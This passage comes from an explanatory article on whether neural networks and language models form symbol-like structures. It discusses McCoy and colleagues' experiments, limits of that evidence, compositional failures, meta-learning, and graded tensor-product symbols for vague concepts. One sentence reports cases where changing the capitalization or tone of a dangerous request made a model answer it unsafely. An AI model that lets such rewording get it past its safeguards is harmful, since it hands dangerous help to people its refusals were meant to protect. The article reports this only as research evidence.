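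They still see a role for symbols. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish the problem a system solves from the process it uses to solve it. Aerodynamics describes what any flying animal has to achieve, and a bird achieves it with feathers and muscles. Similarly, logic may describe correct reasoning even if the process in people's heads only approximates it. For example, knowledge of the world interferes when people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

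The experiments on the insides of networks weaken this argument, which depends on networks having the abilities without symbols. If training creates symbols inside the networks, their success is not evidence that the human mind works without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues allowed for this possibility, writing that the case for symbols in the mind would need new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. Two of them, Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, also worked on the experiments described above.

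But finding symbols in a network does not show that people have them. Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks and transformers gave the same answers by different methods. People differ from language models far more than those networks differ from each other. For example, Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns language from 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions of tokens.

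### How far the evidence goes

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles in their experiments. A formula that counts positions from both ends can imitate a network that counts only from the left, by ignoring half of each role. A good fit therefore shows that the formula includes the structure the network uses, but not that the network uses everything in the formula. The failure of many other schemes and the test with withheld pairs make it unlikely that the researchers simply imposed the structure. On a smaller scale, a 2020 study by Paul Soulos and others had also used a method that found roles automatically.

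The source of the training data is a bigger limitation. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models learn from text written by people who use symbols. The letter lists and ABA patterns also came from simple rules. A network may therefore form symbols because its data have a symbolic structure, and one trained only on photographs or a robot's movements might not need them. Grant and colleagues' counters are a partial exception because the networks never saw a symbol for a number, but each sequence still consisted of separate marks that a program had counted out.

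Networks also fail at some recombinations that symbols should make easy. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into a notation for their meanings. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A program with a variable for the object would accept any noun.

McCoy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way that a network could have compositional structure and still make such mistakes. In an older system for representing words, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was reportedly close to the vector for "queen". But the system was only a table of words whose entries training had arranged in a regular pattern. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, the table would have had no sensible entry for it, however regular the rest was. A network might likewise form regular representations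 only for combinations that appeared in its training.

Training can reduce the problem. In *meta-learning*, a network practises on many small problems that require combining familiar parts in new ways. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used this method to train a network that recombined made-up words much as people do and made some of the same mistakes. Large language models can combine ideas that probably never appeared together in their training data, for instance by writing a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. But they still fail in odd ways. Griffiths and colleagues cite cases in which changing the capitalization or tone of a dangerous request led a model to answer it unsafely.

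Several kinds of network formed something close to symbols when they learned tasks with a symbolic structure from varied data. These results do not establish that intelligence requires symbols. Li and Webb's less experienced networks show that a network can sometimes do such a task without them, though it may then fail on less familiar versions.

### Graded symbols for vague concepts

The experiments also didn't test vague concepts, the difficulty that started the argument over rules. McCoy and colleagues describe all their tasks as fully systematic, meaning that a simple symbolic program could do them perfectly. Whether a letter is third in a list has a definite answer, and the networks never had to decide whether something was a cup. The graded counters don't test vague concepts either, because "15 marks" is an exact concept and a blurred record of it is just inaccurate.

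Tensor products could also represent vague concepts. In a *Gradient Symbol System*, which Smolensky and others have developed, a role can hold a weighted blend of fillers. Suppose Ann fills a vessel that is somewhere between a cup and a bowl. Let "Ann" be (2, 1), "cup" (1, 3) and "bowl" (4, 1), with the same two roles as before. A blend of 0.6 "cup" and 0.4 "bowl" is (2.2, 2.2). Binding this blend to the object role and "Ann" to the subject role, then adding the results, gives (4.2, −0.2, 3.2, −1.2) for the sentence.

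Asking for the subject returns exactly (2, 1), so Ann is clearly the one filling the vessel. Asking for the object returns (2.2, 2.2), which is between "cup" and "bowl" and somewhat closer to "cup". The sentence therefore has an exact structure even though its object is a borderline case. A purely discrete system has to choose one word for the vessel, and a simple classifier can score the vessel but has no way to represent Ann.

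A weight of 0.6 for "cup", like a classifier's probability, could mean either that the vessel is a borderline case or that the system is unsure what it has seen. A system that needs to tell these apart must record the difference separately.

It is also unknown whether trained networks use such blends. McCoy and colleagues suggest extending DISCOVER to look for them, which they think could help explain how language models handle ordinary language, with its mix of strict structure and many matters of degree. A good test would be to show a model Labov's drawings of vessels that gradually change from cups to bowls, measure the blend in the object role, and then edit it. If the model's choice of word changed along the same curve as people's while the rest of the sentence stayed the same, the network would be using graded symbols for a vague concept.
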